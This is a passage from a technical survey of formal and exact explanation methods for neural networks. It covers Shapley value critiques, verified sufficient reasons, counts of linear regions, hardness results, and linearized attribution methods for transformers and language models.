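For the small network at (1, 4) with a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley values are −1 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, averaged over the two orders of switching the features. Feature x₂ has the highest value, although it appears in no minimal reason. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) use cases like this to argue against the method in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal reason. They enumerated functions with a few features, computed the Shapley values exactly, and found irrelevant features with nonzero values. Because sampling error cannot explain these results, they conclude that Shapley values themselves should be expected to mislead decision makers.

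Critics reply that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. In the example, the Shapley values divide a change of 2 in the score, and x₂ does raise the score. The minimal reason concerns the class, which is positive at both the baseline and the input. A lender would need the Shapley values to learn what changed an applicant's risk score, and the minimal reason to learn which facts guaranteed the decision.

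In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva answer that they cannot see any meaning for Shapley values that would not mislead people. They also point out that earlier work justified the method by its guarantee that any feature with no influence on the prediction gets a value of zero. But that guarantee covers only features that never affect the output in any combination, whereas irrelevance concerns one input. In the small network, x₂ is irrelevant at (1, 4) but can change the class when x₁ is 3, since (3, 0) is positive and (3, 4) is negative. A nonzero Shapley value for x₂ is therefore consistent with the guarantee, although a reader could easily assume that the guarantee also covers features that are irrelevant at a single input.

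Computing Shapley values from the class instead of the score removes only part of the disagreement. Let v(S) be the share of the box that is classified as positive when the features in S are fixed. This share is 0.789 with nothing fixed, 1 with x₁ fixed, 0.625 with x₂ fixed and 1 with both fixed. The Shapley values are then 0.29 for x₁ and −0.08 for x₂. Now x₁ ranks first, but x₂ still has a nonzero value because fixing x₂ at 4 makes a positive class less likely when x₁ is unknown. The Shapley formula includes this effect even though x₁ is known to be 1.

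A different choice of v removes the conflict. Let v(S) be 1 if S is a sufficient reason and 0 otherwise:

v(∅) = 0, v({x₁}) = 1, v({x₂}) = 0, v({x₁, x₂}) = 1

The Shapley values are then 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. With this v, an irrelevant feature always gets 0, because adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient. Any sufficient set contains a minimal reason, and that reason does not include the irrelevant feature, so the set is sufficient without it.

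The problem that Huang and Marques-Silva identified therefore comes from the usual choices of v, not from the averaging formula. They propose a measure that respects relevance, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) mentions proposals to combine Shapley values with abductive explanations. However, the repaired values do not show how far any feature moved the score.

### From 20 hidden units to 230,000

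Ignatiev and colleagues used networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. On tables with 9 to 32 features, computing a minimal reason usually took less than a second, and the reason contained 60.5% of the features on average. Their MNIST networks only distinguished between two digits, but each explanation took about 53 seconds to compute and kept 64% of the pixels.

Later systems used larger networks and usually allowed only small changes to each pixel. The table gives average results on MNIST, where an image has 784 pixels:

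| Work | Network | Allowed change per pixel | Pixels kept | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and colleagues | 15 or 20 hidden units, two digits | Any | 501 | 53 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues (VeriX) | Fully connected | 5% | 181 | 175 seconds |

VeriX gives smaller explanations, but its guarantee is weaker because it covers a much smaller domain. This difference in domain also affects the comparison with Anchors, which uses sampling to find features that are almost sufficient. Wu and colleagues pasted the regions chosen by Anchors onto 1,000 other images and found that only 37 of 100 MNIST explanations always kept their class. VeriX scored 100%, but only for pixel changes of up to 5%, which is a much easier requirement than keeping the same class on a completely different background.

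*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced VeriX+, which produces smaller explanations in less time. VeriX+ tries to free a batch of pixels at once and splits the batch in half if the check fails.

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) shrink the network by merging hidden units that behave similarly and replacing exact outputs with ranges wide enough to cover the resulting error. A set of features that guarantees the class in the reduced network also guarantees it in the original. A failed check may be due only to the wide ranges, so the method restores some of the units and tries again. It starts with 10% of the units and adds another 10% each time.

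Bassan and colleagues' MNIST network had seven hidden layers of 200 units, and each pixel could change by 1%. The new method reduced the average time from 208 to 122 seconds, and from about 6.5 hours to 2.8 hours for a traffic-sign network. Stopping early still gives a valid explanation, though a longer one. After 100 seconds on MNIST, the new method had reduced the explanation to 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the standard method. They also checked the sets chosen by Anchors and by SIS, another fast heuristic. On each of the three datasets, at most 25% of these sets were sufficient.

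Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, free many features with a single calculation. Their method replaces the network with a linear bound and adds up the most that each feature could change it. For the small network, let each feature move by up to 1 from (1, 4). Unit B's z is then between −1 and 3, and in that range B's output is at most ¾(z + 1). Putting this into the formula for the score gives

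y ≥ −1.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 3.25

The bound is 2.5 at (1, 4). Freeing x₁ can lower it by at most 1.75 and freeing x₂ by at most 0.25, which leaves at least 0.5. The class therefore stays positive with both features free.

When the bound is too loose to free a feature, FAME keeps it even if it isn't needed. An optional final step passes the remaining features to VeriX+ for exact checks. These are the averages for four networks trained on MNIST or on traffic signs:

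| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME with exact checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

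Boumazouza and colleagues describe their explanations as consistently smaller than those of VeriX+, but the third row is an exception. The speedup without the exact checks is large for the traffic signs, at 11 to 25 times.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) explains the decisions of the largest network in this group, which has about 230,000 ReLU units. Its algorithm, FaVeX, reuses work from one check in the next. The verifier often runs out of time on a network this large. The usual practice is to keep any feature whose check was inconclusive, which mixes features that matter with features the verifier could not rule out. FaVeX labels features with inconclusive checks "unknown" and lets them vary in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find.

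On MNIST, with changes of up to 25% per pixel, FaVeX kept 457 pixels on average. It found counterexamples for 207 of them and left the other 249 unknown. This took 74 minutes per image, compared with about four hours for the usual approach, which kept 452 pixels and found no counterexamples. In one example, the pixels with counterexamples outlined how the digit could turn into another, while the full set covered too much of the image to be informative.

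These results are averages over only three images, and the network had been trained to resist small changes, which makes proofs easier. An ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder to explain.

### Networks that output their own reasons

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, avoid the search by training a network to output a set of features along with its prediction. During training, the network processes each image a second time with only the chosen pixels kept and the others changed. The training loss has three parts:

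L = L_pred + λ · L_faith + ξ · L_card

L_pred penalizes wrong predictions, L_faith penalizes predicting a different class for the changed image, and L_card penalizes large sets. The user chooses the weights λ and ξ.

On ImageNet, the explanations took about 0.0001 seconds each and contained 0.46% of the pixels, but accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points. The chosen pixels were sufficient for 81% of the images. The sets chosen by Anchors were sufficient for 89%, but they were over 40 times larger. On MNIST, the sets contained 1.4% of the pixels and were sufficient for 99% of the images.

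"Sufficient" here means that an attack limited to changes of 12% per pixel failed to alter the class, which doesn't prove that the class can't change. By the same kind of test, Anchors scored 97.5% on MNIST, far above the 25% in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. The networks and domains also differed, so the difference between testing and proving doesn't explain the whole gap. A high score with a tiny set may also reflect a stable network more than a good choice of pixels, since even an empty set is sufficient for an image whose class can't change within the domain.

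### Probable reasons

A guarantee for every input may require fixing many features to rule out a few rare exceptions. A probabilistic sufficient reason S allows some exceptions. If we fix the features in S and draw the others from a chosen distribution, the class must stay the same with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose the free features of the small network are spread evenly over the box, and the required probability is 75%. At (1, 4), the empty set passes because 78.9% of the box is positive, but fixing x₂ = 4 fails because only 62.5% of the inputs with x₂ = 4 are positive. Adding a feature to a probabilistic reason can therefore make it fail, which never happens with a full guarantee.

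One pass of the deletion algorithm no longer guarantees a minimal result either. If it frees x₁ first, x₂ alone is not enough, so it fixes x₁ again. It then frees x₂ and stops with x₁ = 1, although it could now free x₁ as well.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur also define a baseline version, in which every feature outside the set takes one fixed value, such as zero. Checking a set then requires only one run of the network, but the condition can be very weak. For the small network with a baseline of (0, 0), the empty set passes because the network classifies the baseline as positive.

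### Inputs that never occur

A sufficient reason must hold for every input in its domain, including combinations that never occur in practice. In the small network, x₁ has to stay fixed because inputs such as (3, 4) are negative. Suppose that in real data x₁ never exceeds 2 when x₂ is 4. Then x₂ = 4 guarantees a positive class on every real input, and (1, 4) has a second minimal reason. Feature x₂ becomes relevant without any change to the network, so relevance also depends on which inputs count as possible.

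The original guarantee still holds on the real data, because it holds on a larger set that includes them. That caution may be welcome in a safety check, but a reason that depends on a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience is little help to an applicant who was refused a loan. One remedy is to give the verifier constraints that link the features, such as a limit on years of work for each age. This is practical for a table with a few known rules, but nobody can write down constraints that describe all realistic photographs.

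Limiting each pixel to small changes keeps the inputs closer to real images, but the reason is then guaranteed only for those changes. Bassan, Eliav and Gur train the network on altered images, which adds such images to its training data but does not make them realistic. In one of their MNIST experiments, the network kept about five pixels (0.65%), and the rest took random values. The predicted class stayed the same 99% of the time, although a person could not recognize a digit from five pixels surrounded by noise.

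## What exactness costs

Finding the exact formula at one input and the borders of the region where it holds takes little computation, even for a large network, because one input has a single activation pattern. Mapping every region, or proving a guarantee that covers many regions, can be infeasible for a network with a few hundred units, because a small box of inputs can contain millions of patterns.

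### Questions about one region

Matrix products give W, b and one inequality per hidden unit. Woods and colleagues solve one linear program per inequality to remove the redundant ones. A linear program is the problem of finding the highest value of a linear formula subject to linear inequalities. Standard algorithms solve it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

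*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) proves a limit on the average number of inequalities that remain. Each one separates the region from one neighbor, and in a fully connected network with d inputs, regions have at most 2d neighbors on average, whatever the width and depth. The proof excludes special weights, such as those that make borders exactly parallel. The small network is one of these exceptions, but its six regions share seven borders, so they have 2.3 neighbors on average, which is still below the limit of 4.

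For a fully connected network with as many inputs and hidden units as Pensieve (25 and 896), the average list would have at most 50 inequalities instead of 896. Lists for real inputs would often be longer, because regions containing training data had more neighbors than average in Gaines and Bi's experiments.

Computing integrated gradients exactly is also practical. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that in untrained networks, the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units. This fits ExactLine's results on trained networks, where a line had only thousands of pieces. The 2019 paper also finds that the average distance to the nearest border shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of units, so the exact formula at an input covers a smaller neighborhood in a larger network.

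### How many regions there are

Each of N hidden units is on or off, so a network has at most 2ᴺ regions. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, also give the maximum for one hidden layer with n units and d inputs:

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of n. With 100 units and two inputs, this is 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051, while 2¹⁰⁰ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The count is so much lower because each unit's border is a straight line in the plane. The kth line crosses at most k − 1 earlier ones, so it adds at most k regions.

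The maximum number of regions also depends on the number of inputs. The same 100 units can produce up to 1.9 × 10¹³ regions with ten inputs, and up to 2¹⁰⁰ with 100 or more.

Depth can multiply the regions because a layer can fold the input space, so that later layers treat several places alike. A simplified version of Montúfar and colleagues' construction uses two units and one input:

T(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2)

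As x goes from 0 to 1, T rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, which makes two linear pieces. Feeding the result into a second copy of T gives four pieces, and a third copy gives eight. Ten such layers, with 20 units in total, give 1,024 pieces, whereas a single layer of 20 units can divide a line into at most 21 pieces.

Trained networks don't seem to use this ability much. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that in a network with random weights, the average number of patterns per unit of volume is at most

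(T · N)ᵈ / d!

where T is now a constant that depends on the sizes of the gradients and the spread of the units' constants. Depth does not appear in the formula. They then trained networks on MNIST and counted the regions on planes through the origin and two training images. The count started near N²/2, which is 1,800 for three layers of 20 units, and changed little over 20 passes through the data. Results were similar for networks trained to memorize random data, a task on which more regions would have helped. To create many patterns, a unit has to switch on and off repeatedly as the input moves, and this takes large or precisely coordinated gradients that training rarely produces.

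Gaines and Bi's complete counts point the same way. They trained networks with five inputs and layers of 16 units on synthetic data and listed every region:

| Hidden layers | Regions (average) | Maximum for one layer with as many units | 2ᴺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,885 | 6,885 | 65,536 |
| 2 | 269,000 | 242,825 | 4.3 × 10⁹ |
| 3 | 1.78 million | 1.93 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 4 | 5.03 million | 8.30 million | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

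Stacking the units in layers gave about as many regions as putting them side by side, or fewer.

However, the regions are "few" only compared with 2ᴺ, and only when the number of inputs is low. If a network has no more units than inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's bound is 2ᴺ per unit of volume. Gaines and Bi had to stop their search after 8 million regions even in a network with eight inputs and 128 units that predicts house prices.

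Published counts are not always comparable either. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions of a linear region in the literature. The small network has six regions if we count activation patterns but five if we count formulas, because two neighboring regions have the same formula, y = −1.

### Listing every region

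Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, made the first exact counts using integer programming, the approach that Dethise and Canini later used for their maps. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions*, introduced an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of regions:

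1. Start with the whole input space as one region.
2. Take the next unit in the first layer and use a linear program to check whether its border crosses the region. If it does, split the region in two. If not, leave it whole.
3. Repeat for every unit and every region found so far.
4. Treat the next layer in the same way inside each finished region.

The algorithm never visits an impossible pattern, so it avoids most of the 2ᴺ combinations. Balestriero and LeCun compared it with random sampling on single layers, giving both methods the same amount of time. With 128 units and two inputs, sampling found every region. With eight inputs, sampling found 35% of the 386,566 regions, mostly because it misses small ones.

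The region counts are surprisingly low. A layer of 128 random units with two inputs should produce 8,257 regions, but the paper reports 127, probably because the search covered only a bounded part of the input space.

A search whose running time is proportional to the number of regions is still slow when there are many regions. Gaines and Bi use a related search that moves from each region to its neighbors and solves one linear program per unit in every region. For their largest complete map, of a network with 64 hidden units, that comes to about 320 million linear programs. This is why RENTT covers only the regions that contain data. Its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of units.

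### Hardness results

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work grows with their size. These classes matter here:

- NP contains yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- coNP is the same with a short proof of "no".
- Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if we could also solve any NP problem in a single step.
- #P contains the problems of counting how many solutions an NP problem has.

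A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

The reachability problem is to decide whether any input that satisfies some linear conditions has an output that satisfies others. A verifier solves this problem when it checks whether the class can change. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs earlier proofs that the problem is NP-complete. The activation pattern is a short proof of a "yes" answer, because fixing the pattern reduces the problem to a linear program. The problem stays NP-complete even with one hidden layer, one output and only three different weights (one negative, one positive and zero).

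The difficulty arises because ReLU networks can encode logic. For inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes NOT and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes AND. A network can therefore represent any logic puzzle, and finding an input with a positive output solves it.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, classified four questions about models with yes-or-no features:

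| Question | Linear classifier | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features change the class? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | Polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs are positive? | #P-complete | Polynomial | #P-complete |

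*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) uses the term "contrastive reason" for a set of features whose change alters the class, as in the first row. The deletion algorithm doesn't look for the smallest reason because that would require searching over sets of features on top of the coNP checks (second and third rows).

Converting a network into a tree doesn't get around these results, because the table covers only trees that test one feature at a time.

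Computing exact Shapley values for neural networks is #P-hard. If absent features take random values, the Shapley values add up to the network's output for the given input minus its average output, a property called completeness. For a network that outputs 0 or 1 on yes-or-no features, we can therefore use the Shapley values to work out the average output, and from that the number of positive inputs. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) also uses completeness to prove that computing exact values is NP-hard for recurrent ReLU networks.

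Counting regions is #P-hard too, even with one hidden layer. The formula for one layer gives the exact number only when the borders have no special alignment, and the hard cases are the ones with such alignment. Stargalla and colleagues prove that with two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard.

### What hardness does not imply

If the usual assumptions hold, these theorems rule out an algorithm that is fast on every network. They do not show that any particular network is hard to explain. The proofs use networks built to encode puzzles, which may have little in common with a network trained to recognize digits. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation.

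Having few inputs helps, but only up to a point. For a network with d inputs and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of n units, going through every region takes time of roughly n^((ℓ−1)d), which is polynomial in n when depth and the number of inputs are fixed. With one hidden layer of 100 units, this is 10⁴ for two inputs but 10⁴⁰ for 20. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (that a standard logic problem takes exponential time).

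In practice, the difficulty of a check depends mainly on how many units can switch on or off within the domain. Suppose each feature of the small network can move by up to 0.2 from (1, 4). Unit B's z then stays between 0.6 and 1.4, and all three units stay on, so one formula covers the whole domain. If each feature can move by up to 1, B can switch but A and C cannot, which leaves two cases to check instead of eight.

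Verifiers save further work by using bounds. If a unit's z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 3, this is the bound ¾(z + 1) used for unit B in the FAME example. Gokavarapu proves that this bound and the two lower bounds, 0 and z, together give the tightest convex description possible from l and u alone. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, the verifier splits the problem into one case with a unit on and one with it off, and recalculates the bounds. In the worst case, it has to split on every unit that can switch.

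The winner of the 2025 verification competition, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds and splitting in this way. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, which discouraged guessing. The networks ranged from aircraft collision-avoidance controllers, with 300 ReLU units each, to VGG-16, with about 13.6 million. The tools did not necessarily solve every problem for each network.

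These sizes are also for single checks, and one explanation can need many checks. VGG-16 has 150,528 input values, so finding a minimal sufficient reason by checking one value at a time would take about 105 days at one minute per check. FaVeX's network, with about 230,000 ReLU units, is a better guide to how large a network formal explanations can handle.

### Between exact and approximate

An inexact explanation can still be useful if it comes with a reliable limit on its error. VeriSHAP, the algorithm in *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026), computes upper and lower bounds on Shapley values. It groups the combinations of the other features and bounds how much the feature of interest can change the score within each group.

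VeriSHAP can compute the Shapley value of x₁ in the small network at (1, 4), with a baseline of (0, 0). The only other feature, x₂, is 0 when absent and 4 when present. VeriSHAP starts with both cases in one group, where x₂ can be anything from 0 to 4. Simple interval arithmetic then bounds the score between 0 and 4 when x₁ is 1, and between 1 and 5 when x₁ is 0, so the Shapley value lies between −5 and 3. Splitting the group shows that moving x₁ from 0 to 1 changes the score by −2 when x₂ is present and by 0 when it is absent. Each case has a weight of ½, so the Shapley value is exactly −1.

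This split amounts to trying every combination when there are only two features, but with many features, one group can contain thousands of combinations. If the feature's effect is linear across a group, suitable bounds meet without further splitting. Boetius and colleagues report that VeriSHAP handles orders of magnitude more combinations than earlier exact methods. The running time can still be exponential, but a user who stops early has valid bounds. Sampling gives an estimate sooner, and users can check its accuracy against the bounds.

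Probabilistic guarantees scale further than exact ones. If 10,000 random inputs from a domain all get the same class, we can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than about 0.03% of the domain. This is enough for a probable sufficient reason but not for a full guarantee. PICE-Fast also gives a probabilistic guarantee, and NNV, a tool in the 2025 competition, has a probabilistic mode for networks too large for its exact methods.

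A developer who can still choose the network can make it easier to explain. Lee and colleagues' training penalty pushes each unit's z away from zero, which should also leave fewer units that can switch during a check. Barceló and colleagues give a theoretical argument for shallow networks. Under standard assumptions and with limits on the weights, finding the fewest features that change the class is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with six. But training for easier explanations can reduce accuracy, as it did for Bassan, Eliav and Gur's self-explaining network on ImageNet.

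The table compares the main options. The sizes are those that researchers tried, and some methods, such as OpenBox, could go much further.

| Method | Guarantee | Where it holds | Main cost | Largest network reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBox | Exact formula for the score | The input's linear region | Matrix products, plus a linear program per unit to shorten the list of borders | 22 hidden units |
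| ExactLine | Exact integrated gradients | The line from a chosen baseline | One gradient per linear piece | CIFAR-10 classifier with about 14,000 pieces per line |
| Dethise and Canini's maps | Every region's formula and borders | A chosen part of the input space | Solving time with no upper limit | 896 hidden units, with 23 of 25 inputs fixed |
| Full enumeration | Every region's formula and borders | The whole input space | A linear program per unit in every region | 64 hidden units, five inputs |
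| FaVeX | The fixed features guarantee the class | A chosen box around the input | At least one check per feature, many of them inconclusive | About 230,000 ReLU units |
| VeriSHAP | Upper and lower bounds on Shapley values | One input, with chosen background data | Exponential in the number of features at worst | Classifiers for tables and images |
| Self-explaining network | None, but attacks failed to change the class for 81% of images | Small changes to the other pixels | Retraining and lower accuracy | ImageNet classifier |

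## Transformers and language models

In a ReLU network, a hidden unit's slope stays constant until the unit switches on or off. Language models use transformers, in which slopes change with almost any change to the input. Transformers therefore have no linear regions, so there are no region formulas or borders to compute. An explanation of a transformer can still be exact at one input, but it may fail at every nearby input.

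A transformer splits text into tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers, its embedding. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token's numbers separately. Each layer adds its result to a running total, the residual stream, which the model finally converts into a score for every possible next token. Three operations rule out linear regions:

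| Operation | Formula | Why it has no straight pieces | Part to freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation (SiLU, or Swish) | x · sigmoid(x) | The slope changes continuously with x | sigmoid(x) |
| Attention | Σₖ Aₖvₖ | The weights Aₖ are a softmax of products of token features | Aₖ |
| Normalization (RMSNorm) | xᵢ / √(ε + mean of x²) | The denominator depends on every xᵢ | The denominator |

A transformer with ReLU units in its MLP layers would still have the other two.

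### Freezing the multipliers

Each formula in the table is a linear term times a factor that depends on the input. Holding that factor at its current value makes the operation linear and leaves the output unchanged. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses these three substitutions to make a language model linear on one input.

At x = 2, sigmoid(x) is 0.881, so the frozen formula is 0.881x. It gives 1.762, exactly the right output. But sigmoid(x) also rises with x, which the frozen formula ignores, so 0.881 understates the true slope of 1.091. The tangent has the right slope but needs a constant:

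| x | True output | Frozen formula, 0.881x | Tangent, 1.091x − 0.420 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.420 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.671 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.762 | 1.762 |
| 3 | 2.858 | 2.642 | 2.852 |

The frozen formula is correct only at 0 and 2, so it has no validity region around the input. For a ReLU unit, the factor is 1 or 0, so freezing it gives both the right output and the right slope.

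The frozen weight can even have the wrong sign. At x = −2 it is 0.119, but the true slope is −0.091, because the curve dips below zero before it flattens out.

For a single activation, the frozen weight is the average slope between 0 and x. It correctly predicts what happens if x drops to 0, while the gradient is more accurate for small changes. In a whole network, setting one unit to 0 also changes the factors in later layers, so the prediction is no longer exact.

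Attention can produce the same curve. Suppose one token has a score of x and a value of x, and the only other token has a score and value of 0. The softmax gives the first token a weight of sigmoid(x), so the output is again x · sigmoid(x). Freezing a normalization denominator causes a different error. RMSNorm turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into about (0.85, 1.13), but with the denominator frozen, doubling the input would double the output.

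### Paths through attention layers

If a transformer has only attention layers and no normalization, freezing the attention weights leaves nothing but matrix products. Take two layers with one attention head each, where a head is one set of attention weights and values. Then

output = U(I + H₂)(I + H₁)Et = UEt + UH₁Et + UH₂Et + UH₂H₁Et

Here t is the list of tokens, E turns tokens into embeddings, H₁ and H₂ are the heads with frozen weights, and U turns the residual stream into scores. The identity matrix I carries the residual stream past each head unchanged. The four terms are the direct path from the tokens to the output, the two paths through a single head, and the path through both heads.

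This is like the neuron-path expansion of a ReLU network, except that a path can skip layers. The terms sum exactly to the output for the given prompt. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 13¹² paths, or about 2.3 × 10¹³.

The expansion does not explain why a head attends to a particular token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) gives the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after the word "Aunt". A small attention-only model predicts "Sally". With the attention weights frozen, the explanation is that a head copied "Sally" from earlier in the text. This leaves out the more interesting fact that the head chose that token because "Aunt" came before it. Expanding the attention scores as well can reveal this, but each score multiplies features of two tokens, so its terms involve pairs of paths.

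### A language model as one linear map

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applies frozen multipliers to complete language models. The method changes how the software computes derivatives, so that it treats the frozen factors as constants. The result is one matrix Jᵢ for each input token, and the model's output embedding y, from which it predicts the next token, is

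y = Σᵢ Jᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is the embedding of token i. No constant is left over because these models have no constants in their linear layers.

Golden tried this on six model families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, up to a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The sum typically differed from the real output by about a millionth of the output's spread in 32-bit arithmetic and a thousandth in 16-bit. These differences are rounding errors, so the map is exact in principle.

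A match at one input is easy to achieve, so the small reconstruction error confirms that the software works but is not evidence that the matrices explain the model. Any explanatory value must come from how Golden derives the matrices from the model's weights.

Even that derivation involves a choice. Many MLP layers multiply two signals, Swish(u) · z, where u and z are both linear in the layer's input. With u = 2 and z = 3, the output is 5.28. Two treatments reproduce this output exactly but attribute it differently. Golden freezes all of Swish(u), which attributes all 5.28 to z and none to u. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* freezes only sigmoid(u) and halves the gradient through the product, which attributes 2.64 to each.

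The matrices are also too large to read. An embedding in Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 numbers, so each token's matrix has about 9.4 million entries. Golden summarizes a matrix by the few directions it amplifies most and finds the tokens closest to those directions. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the model predicted "most", and the leading output directions corresponded to words such as "most" and "one". Some input directions matched words in the prompt, but others had no clear connection to it.

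Golden states that the map changes greatly a short distance from the input, but considers this less of a problem for language models because their inputs are separate tokens with nothing in between. This reasonably answers worries about tiny changes. However, people often want to know what the model would have predicted if one word had been different, and replacing a word moves the input to a new point with its own matrices.

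### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues also freeze attention weights and normalization denominators, but they replace the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a new network meant to be easier to interpret. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder is trained to reproduce the original MLP outputs with few active features.

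The transcoder only approximates the MLP layers. For an 18-layer model, the largest version had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on a typical token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in 2024, the largest version had 30 million features, with 235 active on a typical token, and an error of 21.7%. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the 18-layer model's MLP layers with the transcoder, its top prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts, which excluded easy ones where the original was at least 80% confident.

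The explanation of a single prompt includes "error nodes", which add whatever the transcoder missed. If an MLP output is 1.762 and the features produce 1.5, an error node adds 0.262. The combined model matches the original exactly on that prompt. But the error node would still add 0.262 if the prompt changed, and nothing in the graph explains where that number comes from. Even a transcoder whose features never became active would match exactly, with a graph made entirely of error nodes.

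An attribution graph shows how the active features, error nodes, input tokens and output scores affect one another. The strength of the connection from a feature s to a feature t is

(activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

where the weight adds up all the linear paths between them, through attention heads and the residual stream. A feature's input is the sum of its incoming connections. A graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. In one example, the default setting left 55 nodes.

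The share of the graph that runs through features is a better measure of quality than the exact match. For the 18-layer model, features and tokens supplied about 80% of the input to the important nodes, and error nodes supplied the rest. About 61% of the influence on the output, traced all the way back, came from the prompt's tokens and 39% from error nodes.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the graphs predict the effects of changing the original model's internal activity. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. In a separate test, they made the same changes in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains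 of steps than for long ones.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The graph contained a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features to features that promote "Austin", and a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity of the "Texas" features with that of "California" features in the original model, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

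This is good evidence for the intermediate step because the test measured the original model's output. Effects on other features can be weaker evidence because the procedure holds activity fixed up to a chosen layer, which makes the direct effects before that layer match the graph automatically.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. Ameisen and colleagues describe two failures. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question, the graph showed that the model copied the letter next to the right answer, but not how it identified that answer, because that step took place in the frozen attention weights. For a disguised request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes.

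### Later versions

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the missing attention step by explaining attention patterns in terms of interactions between features and adding this information to the graphs.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses the model's own neurons instead of a transcoder, which avoids reconstruction errors. The test task was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving about 200 MLP neurons unchanged and setting all the others to their average values preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. Setting only those 200 or so neurons to their averages removed almost all of that preference.

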